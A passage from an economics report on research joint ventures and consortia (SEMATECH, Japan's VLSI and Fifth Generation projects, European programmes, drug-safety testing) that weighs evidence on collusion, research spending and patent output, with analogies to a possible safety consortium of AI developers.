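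She estimated the chance that a firm would join or stay in each venture open to it between 1986 and 2001, in three industries with a history of antitrust cases. She controlled for the firm's size and cash, the number of members, and the expected effect on its research spending. After the change in policy, the average chance of joining fell by the following proportions.

| Industry | Average fall in the chance of joining | Range of estimates |
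|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | 41% | 21–90% |
| Telecommunications | 34% | 20–94% |
| Petroleum refining | 33% | 24–54% |

The 2019 version of *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* gave an average fall of 30%. Because the ranges are wide, the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

Other things changed in the same years. The 1993 extension of the research act should have encouraged more firms to register, so it can't explain a fall. Sovinsky accepts that the internet boom, the arrival of smartphones and the reorganisation of the telephone industry are harder to dismiss. She argues, however, that the effect of leniency varied with a venture's market power, measured by how much of an industry's concentration its members accounted for. Four of eight equal firms, for example, would score one half. Another event in 1993 might have discouraged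 firms from joining ventures, but its effect is less likely to have depended on this score. She also tried other dates for the policy change, and the results suggest that firms responded to the actual dates.

Firms with no intention of fixing prices could also have stayed out of joint ventures. Once a partner could win immunity by reporting a conversation, a company's lawyers might have advised against any regular meetings with competitors. Some firms may also have continued to cooperate without registering. Sovinsky's data can't separate these responses from the loss of a collusive benefit, and she claims only that the results are consistent with ventures serving, at least in part, a collusive function.

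She also found that the leniency changes had no significant effect on firms' research spending, research spending relative to sales, or patents. She offers this as evidence that the policy affected whether firms joined ventures through its effect on collusion, not on research. The finding also suggests that the ventures firms no longer joined had added little research, or at least too little to detect in company accounts.

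The two studies use different methods but share many weaknesses, because both combine the American notices with the accounts of listed companies. Those accounts cover few small firms, and the notices don't record when a venture ends. Sovinsky had to assume that each venture ended in the last year a new member joined, though she reports that other assumptions give similar results.

### Ventures compared with mergers in semiconductors

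A competition authority that worries about a venture should also consider that the firms might merge without it. Gugler and Siebert (2007), in *Market Power versus Efficiency Effects of Mergers and Research Joint Ventures*, compared mergers and ventures in the semiconductor industry, accounting for the fact that firms choose whether to merge or form a venture. They found that the efficiency gains outweighed the effects of greater market power in both cases. They also estimated that ventures would have achieved the same efficiency gains as the mergers.

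Companies often defend a merger by claiming that it will cut costs, but authorities accept the argument only if the savings depend on merging. If a joint research venture could deliver the same savings, it would be the better choice because the firms would still compete for customers. That advantage disappears if the venture leads them to stop competing.

Duso and colleagues report that Gugler and Siebert estimated a rise in market share of about half a percentage point for ventures. They object that an average can hide collusion in some ventures behind cost savings in others. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to. In 1997 Texas Instruments met 22 of its 127 competitors (17%) through its ventures, just below the level at which Duso and colleagues found firms losing share. The semiconductor industry may have had too many firms for ventures to connect enough of them.

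Sovinsky's results for computers and semiconductors, and the memory-chip cartel, suggest that some firms in the industry still wanted to collude. Both findings can be true, since ventures can lower costs enough to outweigh the effect of collusion on price.

### Collusion on the pace of research

Partners can also agree to slow down research, which delays better or cheaper products that buyers may never know they could have had. Sovinsky notes that when the FTC decides whether to challenge a venture, its main concern is whether members could use it to slow or narrow research. Under guidelines since withdrawn, the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A safety venture that included most frontier AI developers would probably fail that test.

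The two kinds of collusion can support each other. In another version of Cabral's model, research costs nothing, but firms still hold it back to protect a price agreement. This can happen when a new product would make price wars less harmful to the firms, for example because demand would grow beyond what either firm could supply. Undercutting then becomes more tempting as the new product gets closer.

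Suppose two colluding bakeries earn 450 each a round from ordinary loaves, and a price war would leave them with nothing. With a new kind of bread, they would earn 600 each if they colluded and 540 if they didn't. Suppose also that δ is 0.8 and that full research effort would certainly produce the bread by the next round. A bakery that undercuts now would lose only 60 a round afterwards, which is worth 240 today, so the two can't sustain a price that earns them more than 240 each. If they reduce their effort so that the bread has only a 90% chance of arriving each round, the risk of a long price war over ordinary loaves lets them sustain a profit of 442 each. Each bakery's expected total rises from 2,640 to about 2,830, while buyers pay more and wait longer for the new bread.

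An agreement between AI developers might be meant to slow their pace, and the market-share test couldn't show whether it was working as intended. Developers that slowed down to make their models safer would lose customers to those that didn't, just as they would if they slowed down to protect their profits. Leniency wouldn't help much either, because it exposes secret agreements, and developers could announce theirs openly. Authorities would need to know what the developers did with the extra time. The legal cases on protective technology discussed later raise the same problem, since rivals can also cooperate to delay equipment that makes their products less harmful.

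## SEMATECH and its members' research spending

In August 1987, 14 American chip makers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium, to improve their manufacturing. Japanese producers had overtaken the American industry two years earlier, and a panel advising the Defense Department warned in 1987 that the decline could threaten national security. The founders included IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard. Together the members had about 80% of American chip-making capacity, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors. Flamm and Wang consider it perhaps the most significant private research consortium formed since the 1984 research act (*SEMATECH Revisited*, 2003).

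The government paid up to $100 million a year through DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and the members paid at least as much. Each member owed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. A company that joined late owed dues for all the years it had missed, a rule meant to stop firms from waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded. Members could leave after giving two years' notice. Foreign-owned companies could not join.

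SEMATECH spent $177 million on a plant and offices in Austin, Texas, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). In 1991, 716 people worked for the consortium. Members had lent 219 of them, typically for two years, and these employees made up nearly 60% of the technical staff.

SEMATECH's members set a joint budget for the common work and shared its results, as in the joint venture cartel of the Kamien, Muller and Zang model. But they did most of their research in their own laboratories, where each company decided alone what to spend and tried to keep the results to itself. SEMATECH therefore does not exactly fit any of the model's four arrangements.

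### From shared processes to shared machines

SEMATECH first planned to do its research in the Austin plant, with more than 80% of the budget going to work inside the consortium. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described a first phase in which the consortium would make two kinds of memory chip at factory scale, followed by phases with finer circuits. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced plants from American suppliers, too little to keep those suppliers in business. SEMATECH then made the suppliers its priority. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mostly contracts with equipment and materials companies.

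GAO attributes the change to the suppliers' decline, but the change probably also made sharing easier. Members often bought from the same suppliers, so a better machine could help all of them while each kept secret how it combined machines into its own process. No single company bought enough to make suppliers adopt common standards. One supplier had been trying to develop 28 subsystems at once to satisfy different customers. A SEMATECH team ranked them, the top ten became the standard version, and development took nine months less. When members compared their manufacturing problems, many found they had been guarding similar trade secrets.

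The nearest equivalent for AI developers would be to pay outside companies to build safety tests that all of them could use, while each kept its training methods private.

Better machines also helped companies that paid no dues. SEMATECH's first contracts barred suppliers from selling the improved equipment to non-members for a year. Suppliers needed customers worldwide to survive, so in 1991 the consortium dropped the ban and kept only the members' right to order and receive new machines first. The president of the market research company VLSI Research warned that non-members could then free ride. But executives of ten non-member chip makers generally told GAO that they had benefited slightly at most. Most said they hadn't joined because they were too small to afford the dues.

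### Two predictions about members' spending

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether SEMATECH led its members to spend more or less on research. Under the commitment hypothesis, members neglect research that leaks to rivals, and the consortium obliges them to pay for it together. Members' total research spending could then rise by up to 1% of sales, the amount of their dues. Under the sharing hypothesis, members had been duplicating each other's research, and the consortium lets them do it once and spend less.

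They described the sharing hypothesis with a formula:

effective research = own research + (1 + λ) · θ · (all members' dues)

Here λ is the government's contribution for each dollar of dues, and θ is how useful a dollar of joint research is to a member, compared with a dollar of its own. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches their dues (λ = 1). The joint budget then equals 28% of one member's sales. If θ is 0.1, the joint work replaces research that would have cost each member 2.8% of its sales. Including its dues, each member spends 1.8% of sales less on research and knows as much as before.

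The sharing hypothesis works only if members must pay a minimum, because otherwise each would leave the cost to the others. Irwin and Klenow also argued that this hypothesis gives no reason for a subsidy, since firms that save money by sharing research should be willing to share without one. The commitment hypothesis does justify a subsidy, because firms would be tempted to let others pay for research whose results leak.

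### The estimated cut

To test these predictions, they used the published accounts of 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors, from 1970 to 1993. For each company, they measured total research spending, including any dues to SEMATECH, as a percentage of sales. Only six of the 14 founders were among the 71 (Intel, Texas Instruments, Advanced Micro Devices, National Semiconductor, Micron and LSI Logic).

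| | Average before 1988 | Average from 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members' research spending rose by 0.9 percentage points as a share of sales, and non-members' by 3.9. Part of the difference could come from companies that entered the industry in the 1980s and spent heavily on research. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past, and allowed for its spending in the previous year, its age and conditions in the industry that year. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. The result held when they left out Intel or moved the starting date by a year.

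They then converted the estimate into dollars. In 1991 the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research. If SEMATECH cut their research spending by 1.4% of sales, they would have spent about $2.5 billion without it. The saving was therefore roughly $300 million a year, or 9% of the whole sample's research spending, which is more than the consortium's annual budget of about $200 million. Sharing can explain this, because one joint project can replace the same work at several companies.

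Irwin and Klenow concluded that the evidence favoured the sharing hypothesis, under which the cut in members' research spending was a gain in efficiency. They also asked the 14 members directly. Of the five that answered, three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending and two said it had let them spend less.

### Who the members were compared with

Firms chose whether to join, and the members had spent more on research than other firms even before 1988. Comparing each firm with its own past removes a constant difference, but it doesn't help if members' research spending was already following a different trend, for example because they had finished expanding their laboratories while younger companies were still building theirs. Irwin and Klenow tried to correct for this by using company size to predict membership, but size was a poor predictor.

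Their method also compares members' spending only with non-members' spending. If SEMATECH led non-members to spend more to keep up, the method would show a cut by members even if members had changed nothing. It would also not show any saving that both groups shared.

Flamm and Wang found that only 11 of the 71 companies in the sample made a broad range of chips. Six of these were the SEMATECH members, which left five close comparisons. Another 27 companies made specialised chips, 10 designed chips but did not manufacture them, 11 made simple components such as single transistors, and 12 did not make semiconductor devices. Flamm and Wang also found errors in the published results. Figures labelled as shares of sales were shares of assets, and vice versa, and one estimated cut of about one point should have been about a hundredth of a point.

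They re-estimated the effect with the original data and then with more companies and years up to 1998. The table gives some of their estimates of the change in members' research spending, in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets.

| Companies compared | Every company counts equally | Larger companies count more |
|---|---|---|
| All 71, to 1993 | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
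| Broad chip makers only, to 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Broad and specialised chip makers, to 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| Broad and specialised chip makers, enlarged sample, to 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) |

The cut is clear only when larger companies are given more weight, which suggests that it came mainly from the largest members. Even this result is fragile, because including the previous year's spending in the equation can bias the estimates when there are few years of data for each company. When Flamm and Wang used a second method that avoids this bias, the estimated cut for broad and specialised chip makers up to 1993 fell to about zero, with a standard error above 1. They conclude that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that their equation doesn't describe the industry well. The $300 million is therefore better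 read as only one possible size for the cut.

### Why spending is a poor measure of knowledge

Even a reliable figure for the cut in members' research spending would not show whether they learned more or less, because a joint venture cartel can spend less on research than independent firms and still lower its members' costs by more.

A cut in members' research spending also doesn't prove that they were avoiding duplicate work. Flamm and Wang point out that a joint commitment by itself lowers research when little of it leaks between firms, as in the 1988 model. Leakage may well have been low in this industry. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *Sematech* that most of what a chip maker learns from production stays inside the company, although a significant fraction spills over. Research results may leak more than production knowledge does, but a cut could still mean that members had agreed to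 compete less hard through research.

Sharing can also raise research spending. Suppose each of two chip makers must spend 60 on preliminary research before it can spend 50 on a product of its own, which will earn 100. Working alone, each would spend 110 to earn 100, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 80 and both go ahead. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to 160, even though no results leak to anyone else. This invented example is adapted from one that Flamm and Wang use to show that the sharing hypothesis predicts a cut in spending only if joint research replaces members' own work. If joint research makes that work more valuable, spending can rise or fall. An AI developer with access to shared safety tests might likewise shrink its own testing team, or begin safety work that had been too expensive.

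They also dispute the argument about subsidies, because companies leave buyers' gains out of their research decisions even when nothing leaks.

Irwin and Klenow also found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales relative to non-members', several times the estimated saving on research. SEMATECH can't be credited with the whole rise, because the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and microprocessors were becoming more important than memory chips. They found no clear effect on investment, and output per worker varied too much from year to year for them to detect one.

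### What members said they gained

Another way to judge the consortium is by its members' rate of return on the projects they paid for. In *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (1996), Link, Teece and Finan calculated this return for a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. Members had never kept consistent records of the benefits, so the calculation relied on their own estimates. When a company would not guess, the researchers counted the benefit as zero, so they thought their figures were probably too low. But companies that did guess could have guessed too high, and Flamm and Wang call the reported values somewhat suspect.

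The study did not estimate how SEMATECH affected its members' own research budgets or what it was worth to anyone else, so it neither supports nor contradicts the estimated cut. Few consortia have been studied even this closely. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, say that both managers and members expect such evaluations to lack rigour.

In 1992, 13 of the 14 founders answered written questions from GAO about their return.

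| Overall return on participation | Companies |
|---|---|
| Broke even or better | 6 |
| Broke even or better for the first time in 1991 | 2 |
| Less than expected | 2 |
| No overall answer | 3 |

SEMATECH's members most valued closer relations with suppliers, better equipment, fewer defective chips and a common way of calculating what a machine costs to own and run. At least eight companies had adopted that method. NCR said that SEMATECH's work had brought new technology into its manufacturing 9 to 12 months sooner. The companies gave these answers while Congress was deciding whether to keep paying half of SEMATECH's costs, so they had a reason to answer favorably. Still, much of what they valued was common standards and methods, which would barely show up in a research budget.

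Stock prices are a source of evidence that doesn't depend on members' opinions. According to Flamm and Wang, John Horrigan found in 1996 that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the value of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The announcements had little effect on members that only made chips, such as Intel. Some non-members also seemed to gain, which suggests that the results were reaching outsiders.

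### Members that left and the end of federal funding

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had drifted from developing processes for more advanced chips to funding equipment companies. LSI Logic and Harris had joined mainly to learn better manufacturing methods that would cut their costs and reduce defects. The move to equipment made cooperation easier for most members, but it removed what these companies had wanted.

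Leaving also became more attractive as outsiders gained faster access to the new machines, though the companies that left did not give that as their reason. Smaller firms had less to gain from joining. Cypress Semiconductor and others told reporters and researchers that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers to work in Austin for a year or more.

Ten of the 12 companies that were members in 1992 told GAO that they would not pay more if the government paid less. Some said that any increase would have to come out of their own research spending. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up the subsidy, and federal funding ended in fiscal 1996. According to Flamm and Wang, the members then paid more than before. The consortium began working with foreign companies in 1995, on equipment for larger silicon wafers. In 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH, with eight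 American members and five foreign ones.

Flamm and Wang regard members' willingness to keep paying as the only certain evidence about SEMATECH, because it shows that a substantial portion of them found membership worth the cost. This is good evidence of private value, although it comes from the companies that chose to stay. It is weaker evidence about total research, which can fall even when an agreement is profitable.

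## Government consortia in Japan and Europe

SEMATECH followed a Japanese example. Japanese ministries sponsored 237 research consortia between 1959 and 1992, with 1,171 member companies, according to Mariko Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*. Many companies joined several, so economists can compare one consortium with another. European governments started similar programmes in the 1980s.

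### The VLSI project

The best-known Japanese consortium ran from 1976 to 1980 and developed ways to make very large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, the next generation of chips. Its members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, which competed in chips and computers. They had not wanted a joint laboratory. In *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983), Kiyonori Sakakibara traces the idea to politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, who feared that IBM would soon launch a computer built on such chips. The companies wanted subsidies without conditions, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) expected them to resist, but they gave in because the money depended on it.

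The project cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which the government lent about 30 billion interest-free. Mariko Sakakibara instead gives a total of 130 billion yen for 1975 to 1985, with 22% from the government. That share is also about 29 billion yen, so the larger total probably includes what the companies later spent on their own to turn the results into products.

About 100 researchers worked in a shared laboratory in a wing of NEC's research centre. They developed machines for drawing finer circuits and studied the silicon crystals on which every member built its chips. Two other laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba, did the applied work. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, Yasuo Tarui, who directed the shared laboratory, thought it succeeded partly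 because he kept to fundamental problems common to all five companies and left out design work close to products.

Companies in a joint venture can send their weaker staff, but Tarui chose the engineers himself and asked the companies to lend them. He mixed people from different companies in each of the six teams. The teams shared results once or twice a month and opened their rooms to one another every Saturday. The managing director, a retired MITI official named Masato Nebashi, said that he mostly went drinking with the researchers to hear their complaints. The companies had taken about a year to agree on research topics and half a year to agree on where to put the laboratory.

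The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the shared laboratory. Researchers from different companies made 16% of the inventions together. The two group laboratories, whose staff were scattered among the companies, exchanged little information. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70–80% in the project's first years to about 50% by 1980.

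METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, credits the project with raising Japan's share of the world chip market from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. But the ministry is judging its own policy, and the five companies also invested heavily in the same period. Kiyonori Sakakibara adds that the project was well timed, because engineers already had many ideas that needed systematic testing, and that IBM gave everyone a clear target and deadline.

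The project's problem was also unusually easy to separate from the rest of chipmaking. As Fujimura (2009) points out in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, the size of a circuit then depended almost entirely on the machine that drew it, so members could improve the machine on its own. In the 1990s and 2000s Japan set up a dozen chip consortia modeled on the VLSI project, but by then materials, machines and transistor designs depended on each other. Two of these consortia, MIRAI and Selete, worked in the same building, yet their researchers learned of each other's results only at open seminars and conferences, and they ended up doing nearly the same research on insulating materials. AI developers might similarly find it easier to share a safety test that works on any model than a safety method that depends on how each model is trained.

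### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 MITI began a more ambitious project, to build computers that reason by logical inference and use many processors in parallel. It spent 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) over ten years and employed about 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The companies lent their staff to a central institute, ICOT.

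| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five chip and computer makers | Those five, plus Oki Electric, Matsushita, Sharp and the telephone company NTT |
| Length | 4 years | About 10 years |
| Laboratories | One shared, two for groups of members | One central institute |
| Target | A known one, to match IBM | An open one, a new kind of computer |
| Main results | Machines and methods that chip makers could use | Research software, prototypes and trained engineers |

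The Fifth Generation project did not lead to commercial products. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, answer critics by noting that its aim was basic research for the benefit of the international community, not stronger Japanese industry. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* criticises MITI for planning basic research as if it were industrial development, with phases and milestones fixed in advance. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* notes that most of the software ran only on the project's own hardware, so outside researchers could not use it or report its faults. An agreement to share results does little good if nobody else can run them.

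Training was the benefit that most observers agreed on. Engineers returned to their companies after about three years at ICOT, and a *New York Times* report of June 1992, which Watkins reproduces, said the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. The praise warrants some caution. Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist who attended the 1992 evaluation workshop, described invited speakers who, one after another, praised the project and urged the MITI officials to extend it, and he compared the scene to psychological warfare (Shapiro 1992).

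Mariko Sakakibara collected 398 questionnaires from senior research managers whose companies had joined Japanese consortia. The managers valued researcher training and greater awareness of research more than any product, and they did not consider the consortia critical to their competitive position.

### Why Japanese firms joined

In the United States, know-how spreads when engineers change jobs. In the period Mariko Sakakibara studied, Japanese researchers at large companies rarely moved to a competitor, takeovers were uncommon, and universities had weak links with industry. Consortia gave Japanese companies another way to learn from each other.

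The consortia also gave companies access to money. A 1961 law let companies form research associations that received tax benefits. Subsidies to individual companies then fell considerably, and a company that wanted a large one had to join a consortium. Some members must therefore have joined for the subsidy, and the reluctant members of the VLSI project certainly did.

Sakakibara distinguishes two other motives. Members that want to share costs divide work that each would otherwise have done alone. Members that want to share skills hope to learn new ones, often to enter a new business. In her survey, cost-sharing mattered relatively more when members had similar abilities or the project was large, and skill-sharing mattered relatively more when their abilities differed.

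She also found that firms were more likely to join consortia if competition in their industry was weak and if they had trouble keeping their results to themselves. Firms with strong research and those that had joined before were also more likely to join. The finding about leakage fits the models better than the American pattern does, since John Scott found that the ventures registered under the 1984 act were not in industries with serious leakage problems. A government that chooses the topics may attract different firms from one that only reduces their legal risk.

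### Did members do more research?

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, followed companies over several years and compared how often each took part in consortia with its research spending and patents. Companies that took part more often spent more on research and got more patents from the same spending. One additional project a year raised a company's patents per unit of research spending by 4% to 8%. The results held when Branstetter and Sakakibara allowed for the chance that productive companies join more often. Their 1997 working paper on the same study attributes part of the gain to knowledge passing between members.

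Unlike members of the Japanese consortia, SEMATECH's members seem to have spent somewhat less on research than they otherwise would have. The two motives, cutting duplicate work and learning from partners, could explain the difference. SEMATECH's members were all chip makers with much duplicate work to eliminate. Many Japanese consortia brought together companies from different industries, and Mariko Sakakibara found that members spent more on their own research when their partners had different technical knowledge or sold different products. Partners with different knowledge offer more to learn, and a company needs its own researchers to learn it. So the same kind of agreement can raise or lower members' research spending, depending on which companies join.

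### Which consortia worked

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to patent categories, so the researchers could count the patents each company took out in those fields before, during and after the project. They also counted patents granted in the United States. Translating and refiling an application abroad is expensive, so companies tend to do it only for inventions they think are good.

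The researchers first compared members with other research-intensive companies, allowing for how many patents each already had in the field. In the year a consortium began, members took out about 63% more patents than the comparison firms. A consortium could hardly have had such a large effect so quickly, so much of the gap probably reflects which firms joined. When the researchers compared each firm with its own past, they estimated a lasting gain from joining of about 5%.

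The timing of the patents suggests a problem with incentives. Members' lead over outsiders fell from 74% in a consortium's fifth year to 14% in its eighth, then rose to 86% in its ninth. Half of the consortia ended four to eight years after they began. Before 1990 the government usually assigned patents from joint work to the consortium rather than to the company that made the discovery, and Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies waited until the consortium closed so they could own the patents themselves. They also say that members may have begun using in their own laboratories what they had learned. Some of the jump may also come from a change in the sample, because the data stop in 1994 and only consortia that started by 1985 have a ninth year. Still, a joint AI safety fund that owned everything its members discovered would give them the same reason to hold results back.

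To find out what made some consortia better than others, they measured how much members could learn from each other by comparing their patents. If *f* and *g* list two firms' patents by field, their technological proximity is

T = Σfₖgₖ / √(Σfₖ² × Σgₖ²)

The score for two firms runs from 0, when they have no fields in common, to 1, when they divide their patents between fields in the same proportions. A firm with 30 patents on drawing circuits and 40 on crystals scores 0.96 with a firm that has 40 and 30, and 0.8 with one that has patents only on crystals.

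They used data on 591 markets to measure rivalry as the share of a firm's product markets in which it meets each of its partners. A small firm that sells one product may meet a large partner in 100% of its markets, while the large partner meets the small firm in only 1% of its own.

The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The percentages convert these estimates into the approximate change in patents in the targeted field when members are one standard deviation closer than average (0.21 for technology and 0.17 for products).

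| Comparison | Closer in technology | Closer in products |
|---|---|---|
| Whole consortia | 0.95 (0.26), or +22% | −0.63 (0.32), or −10% |
| The same firm in different consortia, Japanese patents | 0.47 (0.19), or +10% | −0.22 (0.27), or −4% |
| The same firm in different consortia, growth in US patents | 0.64 (0.11), or +14% | −0.47 (0.16), or −8% |
| As above, also removing differences between consortia, US patents | 1.09 (0.32), or +26% | −0.46 (0.32), or −8% |

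Comparing the same firm in different consortia matters because strong firms might otherwise make some consortia look well designed. The last row compares members within one consortium, so a generous budget or promising topic shared by all of them can't explain the result. In every row, technological proximity helps and rivalry hurts, but the rivalry estimate is clearly different from zero only in the third row and marginally different in the first.

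Consortia also did better when their research was more basic. An increase of one standard deviation in members' ratings of how basic it was, on a five-point scale, went with roughly 33 to 38% more patents. This estimate comes from only 531 cases of a firm taking part in a consortium, and managers may have remembered successful projects as more ambitious than they were. How centrally a consortium ran its research made no detectable difference. Kiyonori Sakakibara considered the shared laboratory the most important reason for the VLSI project's success, but the survey data don't support that as a general rule.

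### How this compares with the models

Technological proximity and rivalry have the effects most of the models predict. The effect of basic research also fits the models, since general results are easier for partners to use and arrive long before products do. Branstetter and Sakakibara note that firms whose current products compete closely may hardly compete over the results of such research.

Proximity measures whether one firm could use another's findings, whereas beta measures how much would leak without an agreement. Proximity is therefore closer to the effective spillover in Leahy and Neary's work on learning, and a proximity score of 0.5 is unrelated to the 0.5 threshold in the 1988 model. The study counts patents, so it doesn't show whether members' research budgets rose or fell, or what buyers paid.

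Mariko Sakakibara's finding that diverse partners raise research spending and the finding that similar partners raise patents can both be true, because the first concerns what firms put into research and the second concerns what they get out for a given input. A company with unfamiliar partners may have to spend more to understand them, while a company whose partners work in its own fields can use their results at once.

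AI developers have similar technology and similar products, so the gain from technological proximity and the loss from product proximity would both apply. Suppose a consortium's members scored 0.9 on technological proximity and 0.7 on product proximity, near the top of the Japanese range, where the averages were 0.47 and 0.17. On the estimates for growth in US patents, the gain of about 31% and the loss of about 22% would almost cancel. On the estimates in the last row of the table, the consortium would do about 24% better than average. These figures come from electronics, machinery and other industries of the 1980s, and nobody knows how well patents would represent safety findings. But they suggest that close rivals can cooperate usefully on research far from their products, as the five VLSI members did.

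### ESPRIT, the Framework Programmes and EUREKA

European governments responded to the Japanese projects with their own. The European Strategic Programme for Research and Development of Information Technology (ESPRIT) began in 1984 and cost $5.6 billion by Mariko Sakakibara's account. Britain started its Alvey programme at about the same time. In 1985 the European Economic Community exempted certain kinds of research agreement from its competition rules, a year after the United States had eased its own. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven recalled in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that companies and universities from different European countries had previously had almost no contact with each other.

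ESPRIT became part of the Framework Programmes, the European Community's multi-year research budgets. The European Commission chooses the topics, invites groups from several countries to apply, and pays part of the cost of the projects it selects. In the early programmes it usually paid up to half of a company's costs. It favoured precompetitive research, partly because public money for products would have distorted competition.

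Under EUREKA, which began in 1985, companies propose their own projects, often close to market. The programme awards a label instead of a grant from a central budget. Each country decides whether to fund its own participants, so partners in the same project may receive different amounts, and some may receive nothing.

In *Research joint ventures and firm level performance* (2002), Luigi Benfratello and Alessandro Sembenelli compared firms in EUREKA and Framework projects with other European firms on labour productivity, productivity after allowing for capital and other inputs, and the margin between price and cost. Firms in EUREKA projects improved on these measures, but those in Framework projects did not.

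This may not contradict the Japanese finding that basic research works best, because the two studies measured success differently. Branstetter and Sakakibara counted patents for up to 15 years after a consortium began. The European study used company accounts over a few years, which favour projects that are nearly ready for sale, so its result may mean only that precompetitive research takes longer to raise profits. A higher margin is also ambiguous, since it could come from lower costs or from weaker price competition.

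### Subsidy or cooperation?

Most of these consortia received public money, so any gain might come from the money, from working together or from both. Suppose a group of firms would file 100 patents a year with neither a grant nor partners, 106 with only a grant, 104 with only partners, and 112 with both. Researchers comparing subsidised consortia with outsiders would find a gain of 12 patents, but they couldn't tell from this that cooperation alone would have added only 4.

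Separating the effects of subsidies from those of cooperation requires data on firms that had only one of the two. Little such data exists for Japan. The government gave few large subsidies to individual companies after 1961, and companies seldom announced private consortia because announcing them would have revealed to rivals what they were working on. Mariko Sakakibara therefore considers data on private consortia a priority.

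Branstetter and Sakakibara accounted for each consortium's budget, including the public share, so that extra patents would not simply reflect extra money. But they had to assume that members spent equal amounts each year. Companies also often ran parallel research when a topic looked commercially promising, and nobody recorded what it cost. Some of the 5% gain could therefore come from spending the researchers couldn't see.

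The differences between consortia are better evidence for cooperation itself, because all the consortia had some government involvement, so the presence of a subsidy can't explain why those with technologically similar members did better. The researchers concluded that design mattered more than money. When they compared the same firm across consortia, doubling the budget was associated with at most 2% more patents. When they compared whole consortia, it was associated with about 21% more. They also accept that poor data on spending could make the effect of money look too small.

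Evidence from Eurostars, a European programme for small research companies, comes closer to isolating the effect of the grant. The programme, which EUREKA runs with the European Commission, ranks applications from groups of firms in different countries, but each country pays only its own firms from a fixed budget. A project can therefore be rejected because one partner's country has run out of money, while a lower-ranked project elsewhere is funded. Paul Hünermund and Dirk Czarnitzki used such cases to compare similar applicants with and without funding in *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program* (2019). On average the grants had no significant effect on firms' growth, though better-ranked projects gained more from them. Every applicant had already found partners, so the comparison separates the effect of the grant from that of wanting to cooperate. It doesn't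 show the effect of cooperation without a grant, because some rejected groups may have dropped their projects.

In the experiment by Acconcia and colleagues, subsidies also got students to cooperate without raising their investment. The Japanese results would be a less reliable guide if AI developers paid for a safety consortium themselves, because MITI could refuse money to companies that would not share a laboratory, while developers that fund their own venture can set themselves easier terms.

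## Drug companies' joint research on safety

Governments in Japan and Europe encouraged rivals to cooperate mainly by paying them. Drug regulators can also encourage cooperation by accepting a new safety test, because every company can then use it when seeking approval for a drug. Joint research on drug safety is therefore probably the closest parallel to joint research on AI safety. Its organisers had the chip industry in mind. *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science* (Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid, 2010) lists computer-chip makers first among the industries that had already cooperated successfully on precompetitive work.

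### Why one company rarely develops a safety test alone

Kidney damage accounts for 8% of drug failures before human trials and 9% of failures during them (Connor, Roberts and Tong, *Drug-induced kidney injury*, 2024). The two standard blood tests, for creatinine and urea nitrogen, detect the damage only after the kidneys have lost much of their function. Poor tests also make companies abandon good drugs, since only 40 to 60% of harmful effects seen in animals predict harm in human trials (National Academies, *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety*, 2009).

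A company that invents a better safety test gains little by keeping it secret. In 2006 drug companies had many of their own tests, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could make little use of the results because no independent party had checked the methods. Checking a test takes data on many compounds, which a single company can't easily afford, and many companies hold the patents on promising tests. Once the FDA accepts, or "qualifies", a test, any company may use it for the accepted purpose (FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification*). In the models' terms, the spillover is then close to 1.

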